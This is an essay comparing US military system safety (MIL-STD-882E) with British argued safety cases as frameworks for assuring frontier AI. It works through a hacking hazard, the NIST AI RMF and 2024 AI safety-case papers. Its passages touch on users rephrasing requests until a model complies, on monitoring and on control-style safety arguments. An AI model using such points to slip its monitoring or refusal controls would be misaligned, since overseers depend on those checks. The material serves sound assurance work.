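# Prescribed system safety and argued safety cases as models for frontier AI assurance

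## What the two approaches are and why frontier AI tests them

Assurance means giving people other than a system's builders justified confidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades with aircraft, reactors, railways and weapons. Companies that build frontier AI (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability) are now expected to do the same, and they could follow the example of two older engineering traditions.

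The task-based approach comes from the American military tradition. A customer or regulator prescribes a set of safety activities. The developer carries them out and logs and rates each hazard, and someone in authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The best-known form is MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, whose current edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. The argument-based approach developed mainly in Britain. The developer or operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Other people then look for flaws in the argument.

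### Hazards, risks and what remains

Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, defines it as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event that kills or injures people or damages property or the environment. In *Safety III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) uses a chemical plant to explain why engineers name the condition as well as the accident. People are harmed when the plant releases a chemical and the weather carries it to where they are. The plant's designer controls only the release, not the weather or where people are, and so treats the release as the hazard to address.

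Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers reduce it by designing the hazard out if they can, and otherwise by adding guards, alarms and training. The risk that remains after these controls is called residual risk, and it may include risk that nobody has identified. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) calls this "unidentified risk" and describes it as real and important but impossible to measure. Some of it is revealed by mishaps, and some is never discovered.

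No one can reduce residual risk to zero, so every regime needs a rule for when to stop. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that cannot eliminate a hazard reduces the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and the acceptable level is whatever the designated authority will accept without further mitigation. British law sets a stricter test. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a demonstration of this as a fundamental requirement of a nuclear safety case. Under this test, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the operator must keep reducing risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose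 a guard costs £120,000 and averts harm valued at £100,000. The guard would fail the ordinary test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit it, because a cost one-fifth above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

### Where they came from

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, with 8,547 people killed, and investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. The intercontinental missiles of the same period had no pilots, so pilot error could not explain their accidents. To field them quickly, the Air Force built the missiles and their silos while it was still testing the design and training the crews. It also made every engineer and manager responsible for safety without assigning the job to anyone in particular, so problems at the interfaces between subsystems went unnoticed. Leveson recounts that four Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos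 within 18 months of the fleet of 71 becoming operational. The Air Force had planned to keep the weapon for at least ten years but retired it in under two. Aviation had until then relied heavily on "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating a crash, correcting its cause and flying again. This was too dangerous for missiles with nuclear warheads because it corrected problems only after an accident.

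In April 1962 the Air Force issued Exhibit 62-41, a safety specification for ballistic missiles. In July 1969 the Defense Department published MIL-STD-882, which extended the method to all the services and to the whole life of a system. The 1969 text lacked much of what people now associate with the standard, including the risk matrix, a table that turns a severity category and a probability level into a rating. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* dates the probability levels to 1977 and the first matrix, in an appendix, to 1984.

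The British approach began with nuclear licensing. Operators are licensed under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and the licence conditions that ONR enforces today require them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to review it periodically. Two official reports pushed other industries in the same direction, the Robens Report of 1972 on health and safety at work and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform whose destruction in 1988 killed 167 people. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) summarises the reports' criticisms of detailed rules. A company met its legal duty by carrying out every required action, so if those actions proved insufficient, the regulator appeared to be at fault. The rules were also based on past experience, which made them a poor guide to new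 designs, and they continued to require whatever was good practice when they were written.

Offshore operators have had to produce safety cases since the early 1990s. The defence sector also adopted the practice, and its most notorious failure there involved an RAF Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people aboard. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls the loss a pure technical failure. Britain extended the safety case requirement to high-rise housing in October 2023, after the Grenfell Tower fire, according to AmSECT, a professional society for heart-lung machine operators.

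### What separates them

Penny and colleagues use a cliff to illustrate two styles of rule. A prescriptive regulator requires a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-based regulator requires that people be prevented from falling over but leaves the means open.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, drew the distinction more finely, and she repeated her scheme three years later in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. In her scheme, prescriptive regulation governs either the product or the process. Product rules may require a specific design, as electrical codes do, or a general kind of protection, such as the layered defences of a nuclear plant. Process rules may cover how people develop the whole system, as the aviation software standard DO-178B does, or only the safety engineering, as MIL-STD-882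 does. Goal-based regulation sets a measurable outcome and usually lets the developer choose how to achieve it. One of her examples requires a piece of aircraft equipment to have less than a one in a thousand chance per flight hour of giving undetected false information about its own accuracy.

This scheme does not map neatly onto the two traditions, with prescription for the Americans and goals for the British. Leveson has pointed out that an order to write a safety case is itself a prescription. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating the North Sea for the British government, grants this in *Review of Leveson Paper* only in a "narrow, academic sense", because the company decides what to argue. But another contributor to the mailing-list thread objected that English law specifies precisely what an offshore or railway safety case must contain. Lord Cullen recommended a mixture of both kinds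 of rule. John Spriggs of NATS, the British air traffic company, recalled customers asking for safety cases long before goal-based regulation reached him in about 2001. In those cases, the supplier roughly said that it had done what the customer told it to do, gave proof, and added that it had also dealt with the hazards it found along the way and so considered the system safe enough for the customer's purpose. The US National Academies have complained that people use the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently and often misleadingly, and this debate supports that complaint.

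The two traditions differ in whether anyone has to write down the argument for safety. A programme working to the mandatory core of MIL-STD-882E must keep a record for each hazard: its rating, the controls chosen, the check that the controls work, and the formal acceptance of any remaining risk. The core does not require an argument that the list of hazards is complete, or that all the entries together amount to a safe enough system. A customer can buy something closer to that argument, a safety assessment report, as an optional task. The purpose of a safety case is to argue that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) insists that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of best practices qualifies. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and the reader presumes the system unsafe until convinced.

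The two approaches also divide responsibility differently. On an American defence programme, the government is the customer. Its programme manager and the contractor document the safety approach together, and a government authority accepts the risk. In the British offshore regime, the "duty holder", broadly the company that operates the installation, must make the safety case itself, and the regulator's job is to challenge it.

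Someone reviewing a hazard log under MIL-STD-882E therefore asks whether the contractor did the work and whether each remaining risk is low enough to formally accept, while someone reviewing a safety case has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, write that an operator must do two things to satisfy a regulator: have a safe system and produce explicit evidence that its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

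The American standard, MIL-STD-882, is more flexible than a checklist, though its critics call it one. Customers have been able to tailor it since 1969, and the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) made selective application compulsory. Today, if a contract names no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are binding. Those still require the programme to search systematically for hazards in hardware, software, interfaces with people, and the setting of use. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* describes the standard as specifying what developers must do and letting them decide how. The Defense Department removed the task descriptions altogether in the 2000 edition. McAllister and Turner, an Air Force engineer and a Raytheon engineer who were presenting drafts of the next edition, judged the result too watered-down ("We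 overdid it"), and the department restored the tasks in 2012.

People who write safety cases also use logs and prescribed analysis. An engineer in the same mailing-list thread described a three-year rail project with a staff of 50. At the end of the project, the engineer checked that every hazard in the hazard log had evidence of corrective action. The safety case was a clean way of presenting that work to the rail authority. The Civil Aviation Authority's draft rules for air traffic software, known as SW01, were based on argument and evidence, but they also called for a hazard analysis of every design decision. In practice, the two approaches share most of their analysis and record-keeping. They differ on whether that work, properly done and recorded, is enough to justify a release, or whether someone must also defend the conclusion that the records show the system is safe enough.

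### What frontier AI strains

Suppose a company is about to release a new general-purpose model to anyone with an online account. Its staff have recorded one hazard, H1: the released model lets a person with little skill break into a company's network. The break-in could then cause losses, such as stolen customer records or a factory shutdown. H1 is plausible, since Buhl and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI systems could already help with cyber-attacks.

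The developer is in roughly the same position as the designer of the chemical plant. It cannot patch the victim's servers or choose its users' motives, and can only change what the model will do for them, who gets access and how closely anyone monitors use. H1 does not fit the older vocabulary well, because MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that does *unintentional* harm, and the harm in H1 is unintended by the developer but intended by the intruder.

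Both approaches start from the system's intended use. Analysts under MIL-STD-882E identify hazards by considering the intended use and the operating environment, and a safety case holds only within a stated context. That works for London's Docklands Light Railway, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives as an example of an older, well-controlled autonomous system, with barriers keeping people off the tracks and signals managing the trains. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues accept that a frontier model's context will often be widespread release to many users who can do open-ended things with it. In H1, a request for help with scanning a network might come from a paid security tester, a student or a thief, and no team can list every such use, let alone argue through each one. Even a careful team may therefore address the wrong risks, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists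 in critical systems, put first among the failures they describe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025).

Behaviour is even harder to specify. Under SW01, an air traffic operator argues from a specification, showing that the safety requirements are right, that the software meets them, and that nothing else in the software compromises safety. Developers of a frontier model write no comparable specification. They train the model and then learn much of what it can do by testing it. No component has the stated function of exploiting a server, so an analyst who examines the system part by part will not find H1, and a test that fails to elicit the ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Leveson has long warned that software accidents usually stem from flawed requirements, with programs doing exactly what was specified. With a frontier model, engineers don't even have a full set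 of requirements to check for flaws. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on US defence procurement, the amended standard now requires programmes to assess hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence, but requiring an assessment does not provide a method for carrying it out.

There is also no record from which to estimate how often the most serious harms will occur. Analysts under MIL-STD-882E draw on mishap data and lessons from similar systems, and the standard describes representative data on how often a hazard occurs as generally preferable. The catastrophes that concern Buhl and colleagues would kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no regulator can wait for enough of them to estimate a rate. H1 is less severe, and investigators can count ordinary break-ins from the traces they leave. But a new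 model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and different safeguards, so the old model's record is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Writing an argument does not remove this difficulty, because the argument still needs evidence and there are no relevant failures to count.

Like frontier AI developers, the missile engineers of 1962 could not learn from accidents, but they did have drawings of the system they were trying to make safe.

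## Prescribed tasks and hazard logs, from MIL-STD-882E to the NIST AI RMF

Most of the safety work in a programme under MIL-STD-882E consists of studying a design and changing it before anyone gets hurt, so drawings matter. The Department of Defense standard contains eight elements that every such programme must complete and 25 optional tasks that a customer can add by naming them in the contract.

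### The eight elements

Suppose a contractor is building a portable power unit for the Army whose lithium battery can overheat and catch fire. The first element is to write down how the programme will manage such hazards. The government's programme manager and the contractor start from the contract and any laws, standards and design rules that apply to the unit. They produce a description of how safety work fits into the rest of the engineering, a list of applicable requirements, and a procedure for getting the government's formal acceptance of risks. They also set up the hazard log, which the standard calls a hazard tracking system.

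The second element is to find the hazards. Engineers search the whole design and its surroundings, consult the accident record, and consider every stage of the unit's life up to disposal. They record the hazards they find, including the battery fire, in the log.

In the third element, engineers use the risk matrix to rate each hazard High, Serious, Medium or Low. The first rating stays in the log as a fixed baseline, so anyone can later see how much the controls had to reduce the risk.

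For the fourth element, the team lists possible controls and estimates how far each would reduce the risk. The standard ranks controls from most to least effective. For the battery, the ranking might look like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material, such as a battery chemistry that cannot catch fire.
2. Change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, for instance by spacing the cells so that a fire in one does not spread.
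3. Add a device that interrupts the sequence of events, such as a switch that disconnects an overheating battery.
4. Add a warning, such as a temperature alarm.
5. Provide signs, procedures, training or protective equipment, such as a label telling soldiers to keep the unit out of the sun.

The controls near the top work whatever the soldier does, while those near the bottom depend on somebody noticing an alarm or remembering a label. For hazards in the two most severe categories, programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. They can record a hazard as "Eliminated" only if it no longer exists, so adding a warning or a training course is not enough.

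The fifth element is to select from the candidate controls, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and build the selected ones into the system. The contractor reports progress at the programme's technical reviews. In the sixth, engineers check that each control is in place and that it works, since a cut-off switch could be fitted to every power unit and still act too slowly. They may use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, and record the results in the log.

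The seventh element is acceptance, in which a designated government authority must accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. The authority receives the ratings and supporting documents for a specific configuration of the system, and its formal decision goes into the log. If the risk is High or Serious, a representative of the users must also formally agree. One system may need several of these decisions, for example one before a field trial and another before it enters service.

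The eighth element covers the rest of the system's life. The programme office keeps the hazard log current as equipment, users and missions change and as mishap reports arrive. If soldiers start using the power unit in hotter places than expected, the engineers rate the fire hazard again. If the risk has gone up, the authority has to decide again whether to accept it.

MIL-STD-882E requires a "closed-loop" log but does not define the term. The required contents suggest that each entry follows a hazard from its first rating to the acceptance of any remaining risk, and that new information reopens the entry. Both the contractor and the government have access to the log. The loop applies to record-keeping, so an authority can still accept a serious risk that nobody has fixed.

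### The optional tasks

The eight elements are mandatory even when a programme's contract names no tasks. The customer has to name each task it wants, because no task automatically includes another. Many tasks add detail to work that the elements already require. For example, a contractor doing a preliminary hazard analysis (Task 202) must consider 20 specific sources of hazards, including energy sources, inadvertent activation and software commands that arrive at the wrong time.

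The eight tasks in the 100 series cover management work, including plans, working groups, audits, progress reports and the hazard log. A contractor writing a system safety program plan (Task 102) has to name the key safety staff, summarise their qualifications, and set out the schedule and methods of analysis.

The 200 series has ten analysis tasks, several of which progressively widen the scope of analysis. Early in development, the contractor compiles a preliminary hazard list (Task 201), partly from the accident reports and hazard logs of older systems. Analysts later examine each subsystem (Task 204) and then the integrated system (Task 205), looking for hazards that can't be found by studying each part alone, such as simultaneous failures or a fault that disables several parts at once. Task 209 extends the analysis to networks of systems that work together. Other tasks cover design requirements,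 operation and support, functions, health and the environment.

The four tasks in the 300 series produce evaluations for decision-makers. In a safety assessment report (Task 301), the contractor combines the log data, test results and remaining risks, and states whether the system is ready for testing, use or the next phase. Under Task 304, the contractor examines every proposed engineering change for new hazards. The 400 series has three verification tasks, two of which concern explosives. In the third, more general one (Task 401), the contractor tests safety-significant hardware, software and procedures, and considers inducing or simulating failures to see how each responds.

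An AI developer could adopt some of these tasks almost unchanged. It could compile a hazard list before training begins, and a company that frequently updates its model has good reason to review every change for new hazards. Subsystem analysis is harder to transfer because an analyst can treat a misuse filter or an account system as a subsystem, but cannot isolate the model's hacking ability in the same way.

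### What the 2023 amendment says about AI

The Defense Department amended MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a standards catalogue, lists the amended text as current. AcqNotes states, without a citation, that programmes must assess hazards from AI. The evidence suggests that the amendment did not add this rule, though a reader could easily conclude that it did.

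Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, listed the changes a month after the amendment appeared. The amendment was meant to bring civilian harm into safety reviews of future weapons. The department added a definition of civilian harm and put measures to reduce it among the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. The other changes were minor edits to citations, wording and layout. None of the changes concerned AI or autonomy. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), gave a matching account a year later in their slides, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. The 2012 edition already covered autonomous software, though, through its categories for how much control software has over hardware.

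The Department of Defense deals with autonomy mainly in documents other than MIL-STD-882E. One is the policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and DeLuca and Vega's summary of it refers designers to MIL-STD-882E. A separate guide, which the department announced in *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, offers safety principles for unmanned systems and assesses the state of AI. The department's testing guidance, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that black-box software or AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also says that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test it.

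A new edition of the standard may cover more. A Pentagon working group first looked for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. According to Hales, it identified 31 possibilities, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one in December 2022. The group then studied the military standard's weaknesses and had found 62 gaps by October 2024. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, described a plan to fix them in stages, through editions F and then G, if the Pentagon decided to keep the standard. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), dated 1 May, still refers to edition E.

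### H1 in the log

Under Task 106, the optional hazard log task, each entry has 19 fields. The table below shows them filled in for H1, the network break-in. The last column gives an estimate of whether a well-run developer could complete each field before release.

| Field | Entry for H1 | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The released model lets a person with little skill break into a company's network | Yes |
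| System | The model, with its filters, accounts and monitoring | Yes |
| Subsystem | The misuse filter and account checks; no identifiable part of the model holds the hacking ability | Partly |
| Applicability | Version numbers of the model and the filter | Yes |
| Requirements references | Company safety policy, usage rules and any relevant law; no specification of how much help is too much | Partly |
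| System mode | Chat, or use as an agent with tools; customers can create further modes | Partly |
| Causal factor | A malicious user, the model's skill, a filter that misses the request, an unpatched server; the origin of the skill in training is unclear | Partly |
| Effects | The intruder gains control of computers on the network | Yes |
| Mishap | Stolen customer records or a factory shutdown; the standard's definition covers only unintentional harm | Partly |
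| Initial risk code | Severity arguable from past break-ins; probability unknown | No |
| Target risk code | A level to aim for, with no reliable way to tell whether the controls reach it | No |
| Event risk code | A separate rating for a limited trial or the full release; probability again unknown | No |
| Mitigation measures | Training the model to refuse, a filter, identity checks, account monitoring, usage rules | Yes |
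| Hazard status | Open | Yes |
| Verification and validation method | Attempts by skilled testers to get past the controls; trials with novices; a failed attempt proves little | Partly |
| Action person | The head of the safeguards team | Yes |
| Record of risk acceptance | An executive's signature, title and date; no outside authority | Partly |
| Hazard management log | Dated history of changes to the entry | Yes |
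| Hazardous material data | None | Not applicable |

On this estimate, the developer could complete eight fields and make a fair attempt at seven more. The three it could not fill reliably are the risk ratings, and the acceptance decision depends on them. The developer could still enter ratings, because programmes under MIL-STD-882E choose a probability level from verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible" when no frequency data exist. The resulting code would look the same as one based on years of accident reports.

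The order of preference among controls also works differently for H1. The surest way to eliminate the hazard is to build a model without the skill, but that may be impractical because a model that can find a flaw in a server is also useful to the people who repair it. The next option is a design change, which here means training the model to refuse. For a battery, a design change is usually more dependable than an added device. But a user can rephrase a request until a model complies, so a separate filter that the user cannot argue with may be the stronger control, even though it ranks lower. The bottom of the ranking transfers more easily. A usage policy that forbids hacking is a procedure, and the developer should not rely on it alone because a shutdown costing $10 million or more would put H1 in the most severe category.

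### What prescribed work does well

One strength of the task-based approach is that a team working from a list of 20 sources of trouble has to consider some that its members might not have thought of, or might have preferred to ignore. The system-level analysis also requires the team to examine the interfaces between subsystems, where the Air Force's missile programme went wrong. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the point where a customer connects the model to a tool that can run commands. No list is guaranteed to be complete, and lists that engineers drew up for hardware do not include a user who lies about being a security tester. But a company can add that hazard to its own list, and every later team will then have to consider it.

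The log also makes decisions traceable. If an intruder used the model to break into a factory's network, an investigator could look up H1 and find which version of the filter was running, how the company had tested it, who was responsible and who had accepted the remaining risk. On a defence programme, the government keeps the system configuration and the documents behind each acceptance for the life of the system, so the record does not depend on the contractor.

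A shared vocabulary lets officials compare hazards across programmes. Engineers on a ship and engineers on a missile use the same severity categories, probability levels and risk levels unless the department formally approves a substitute. The working group valued this enough to list the lack of a mandatory risk matrix as a fault in the standard it rejected. AI companies have no common scale, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "medium".

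Prescribed work also starts early. The contractor compiles the preliminary hazard list soon after it begins to analyse possible solutions, when the strongest controls are still available. According to Task 210, on environmental hazards, starting early is typically the most cost-effective approach, and designers may find it hard to remove problems that early decisions have created. An AI developer that opens its log before training can still choose what data to include and plan the filters and account checks along with the model. If it first records H1 a week before release, withholding the model may be the only way left to eliminate the hazard.

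### The four functions of the NIST AI RMF

The nearest American counterpart for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released it on 26 January 2023 after workshops and public comment on several drafts. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each with its own categories and subcategories. Govern covers the whole organisation, while an organisation can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular stage. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. One subcategory from each function shows how the framework would apply to H1.

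Under Govern 2.3, executives should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. To satisfy it, the company releasing the model would identify the executives responsible for the release. NIST does not specify their rank or require them to be independent of the people who want to release it.

Under Map 5.1, the organisation documents how likely and how large each impact is, based on expected use, past use of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. This task closely resembles the second and third elements of MIL-STD-882E, and as with that standard, there is no relevant record for H1.

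Measure 2.6 comes closest to the argument-based approach. The organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and demonstrates that it is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. For H1, the company would test how much the model helps a novice break into a practice network. NIST warns that opaque systems complicate such measurements, and that a system meant to assist or replace human activity needs some human baseline. Here, the baseline would be what the same novice could do without the model.

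Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) lists explicit go/no-go processes among the benefits users can expect. The company chooses which test result on H1 would mean "no-go".

### How far the framework belongs to this tradition

People often place the AI RMF in the task-based tradition, and there are good reasons to do so. It organises safety work as a set of documented activities, in much the same sequence as MIL-STD-882E: finding risks, assessing them, treating them and monitoring what remains. Even Measure 2.6, which calls for a demonstration of safety, does not require the structured argument of a safety case.

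NIST states in the framework's core that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", the label critics attach to this tradition. In the Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions, NIST likewise invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a separately published introduction, describes the framework as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use.

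Being voluntary does not by itself set the framework apart, since a defence programme follows MIL-STD-882E because of a contract or a department policy, and a customer could write the AI RMF into a contract too. The greater difference is in what the customer could then enforce. The Pentagon's working group drew up ten features that any replacement for MIL-STD-882E must have, and Hales lists them. The AI RMF would fail on at least four:

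- It has no risk matrix compatible with the department's and no requirement for formal risk acceptance.
- It does not specify the contents of a hazard log.
- It does not rank controls in order of preference.
- NIST did not write it as binding contract language.

The working group rejected another standard for shortcomings of this kind. That standard was a rival to MIL-STD-882E, whereas NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every size, from hospitals to software firms. NIST could hardly have set one risk limit for all of them, so it left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The AI RMF therefore shares the activities and record-keeping of the system safety tradition, but lacks the fixed scale and outside decision-maker that give a defence customer some control over the result.

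### The 2024 profile and the pending revision

NIST publishes profiles that adapt the framework to particular technologies and sectors. Its profile for generative AI, published on 26 July 2024, covers twelve risks that such systems create or make worse, and proposes actions for managing each one. Under information security, it describes how generative AI could lower the barriers to hacking, which is close to H1. NIST wrote the profile for the models of 2024, and its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists no later edition. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. It is intended more for the operators of that infrastructure, who might be H1's victims, than for the companies that build frontier models.

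NIST describes its revision of the AI RMF as "in progress" and still publishes the 2023 text. It will update the Playbook after it finishes the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended more than 90 actions, over 25 of which name NIST, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). One of these was to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions would not affect how a company handles H1, and they would not add a risk tolerance or an acceptance authority.

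### What conformity would tell an outsider

If the company releasing the model truthfully announces that it follows the AI RMF, an outsider can infer that it has probably assigned responsibility for AI risks, written down how it assesses them and set up some process for deciding whether to release a system. A company without these things is less likely to notice H1.

The outsider learns much less about the model. The announcement does not include which subcategories the company adopted, how thoroughly it applied them to this release, the model's results on tests of hacking ability, or how much risk the company would accept. Two companies could follow the framework, find that their models help novices equally, and reach opposite decisions. NIST also had no evidence in 2023 that following the framework makes systems more trustworthy. It left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to "future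 NIST activities" and encouraged users to do their own.

The public would also learn little from a claim to have followed MIL-STD-882E, because only the contractor and the government can read the hazard log. The government can look up the entry for a particular hazard in a particular version of the system. Outsiders who want to know about an AI model need something similarly specific. NIST has begun work on public documents of this sort, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). In July 2026 NIST issued draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation and invited comments until 16 September. It plans to give a final draft to a standards organisation after further rounds of comment.

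## How an argued safety case is built for an AI model

A safety case covers one system in one setting, so it can give outsiders specific information that a company's general claim to follow the NIST framework does not.

### The parts of a case

Suppose the company that recorded H1, the hazard that its model lets an unskilled person break into a corporate network, now has to write a safety case for the model's release. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence.

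The company first states its objective as a top-level claim that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of break-ins. It must then define "unacceptable". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set their limit in words, though they concede that this leaves plenty of room for interpretation. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest false rigour. For H1 a verbal limit is the more honest choice, because the company has no sound way to estimate the probability. The limit must still be definite enough for a reviewer to tell when a test result breaches it.

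The scope sets the conditions under which the claim holds: the version of the model, its safeguards, who can use it, and how long the case remains valid. In Buhl and colleagues' example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer also allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The H1 case would also lapse if the developer let people download the model, because it could no longer monitor them or take the model offline.

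The claim that a model poses "no unacceptable risk of break-ins" is too broad to test, so the company divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to test with evidence. The argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the sub-claim is that the model cannot find flaws in real servers, and the evidence is its scores on hacking exercises, the company has to explain why performance on the exercises predicts performance on real servers.

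The company also states its assumptions, such as that nobody will steal the model, and records defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. One defeater for H1 is that the testers may have used poor prompts and so underestimated the model. The company can answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt on record for whoever decides on the release. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes these doubts a distinct part of the case, alongside the positive argument and an account of the remaining risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for AI. Writing down defeaters partly answers Leveson's objection that people who set out to argue for safety tend to look for supporting evidence.

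Whatever its structure, the case has to end in a claim about an outcome, such as "The model is safe enough to release." "We tested the model with the best available methods" would not do, because it describes a process and would be true even if the tests had shown that the model was dangerous. Buhl and colleagues also rule out top-level claims about the product, such as "The model's design follows a safety standard." Facts about testing and standards belong in the case as evidence, and the developer has to explain what they imply about the risk. Otherwise a company could comply fully and still be unsafe, which is the fault Penny and colleagues found in detailed rules.

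### Two notations

Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram so that reviewers can trace each claim down to its support. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the top-level claim is called a goal and goes in a rectangle. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, for example "consider each way an unskilled user could get into a network". Smaller goals follow, and each branch ends in a "solution", meaning a reference to data or results. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. GSN is well established in British defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

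Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named for its three main elements. Goemans and colleagues chose it because it is simpler to read, and they rely on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test, such as exercises in place of real servers. Each argument comes with a side-claim stating what has to be true for it to work. The side-claim for decomposition is that the parts cover the whole, and the one for substitution is that the two things are similar enough.

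Neither notation guarantees sound reasoning, and Goemans and colleagues' diagram has a gap. They divide hacking risk into conventional attacks, which testers can list and try, and novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance. They offer three pieces of evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks: the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues, safety and law researchers at the University of York, object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. They have a point, because the evidence shows that the developer could respond to a novel attack, not that there is no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues also list two defeaters: harm could spread faster than the monitors react, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

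### How the method reached frontier AI

Three papers from 2024 supplied most of the vocabulary that AI developers and governments now use. The first, from March, was by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They adapted an engineering technique for analysing failures into a six-step procedure:

1. Define the AI systems, their supporting infrastructure and the decision at hand.
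2. Specify the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the models.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems, such as a model together with the filter that checks its output.
5. Assess the harm each subsystem could do alone.
6. Assess the harm that subsystems could do by interacting.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" also sorts arguments for safety into four types, which it illustrates with reasons to believe a diamond won't be stolen. A robber will not steal it because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). In the fourth type, the head of a security service vouches that the diamond is secure (deference).

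In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues connected safety cases to the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies had begun to publish. A framework is a company-wide policy that typically lists which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In a safety case, the company applies this policy to one model and also has to justify the policy. Even if the model falls below every threshold in the framework, the company still has to argue that models below those thresholds are safe enough. Buhl and colleagues proposed that one team write the case, a separate team or an outside auditor review it, and senior managers or a regulator then decide.

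The third paper, Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for hacking, came out in November. Its authors were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In its summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute said that evaluators already make an inability argument implicitly whenever they cite tests of dangerous capabilities to show that a system is safe.

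### H1 as an inability argument

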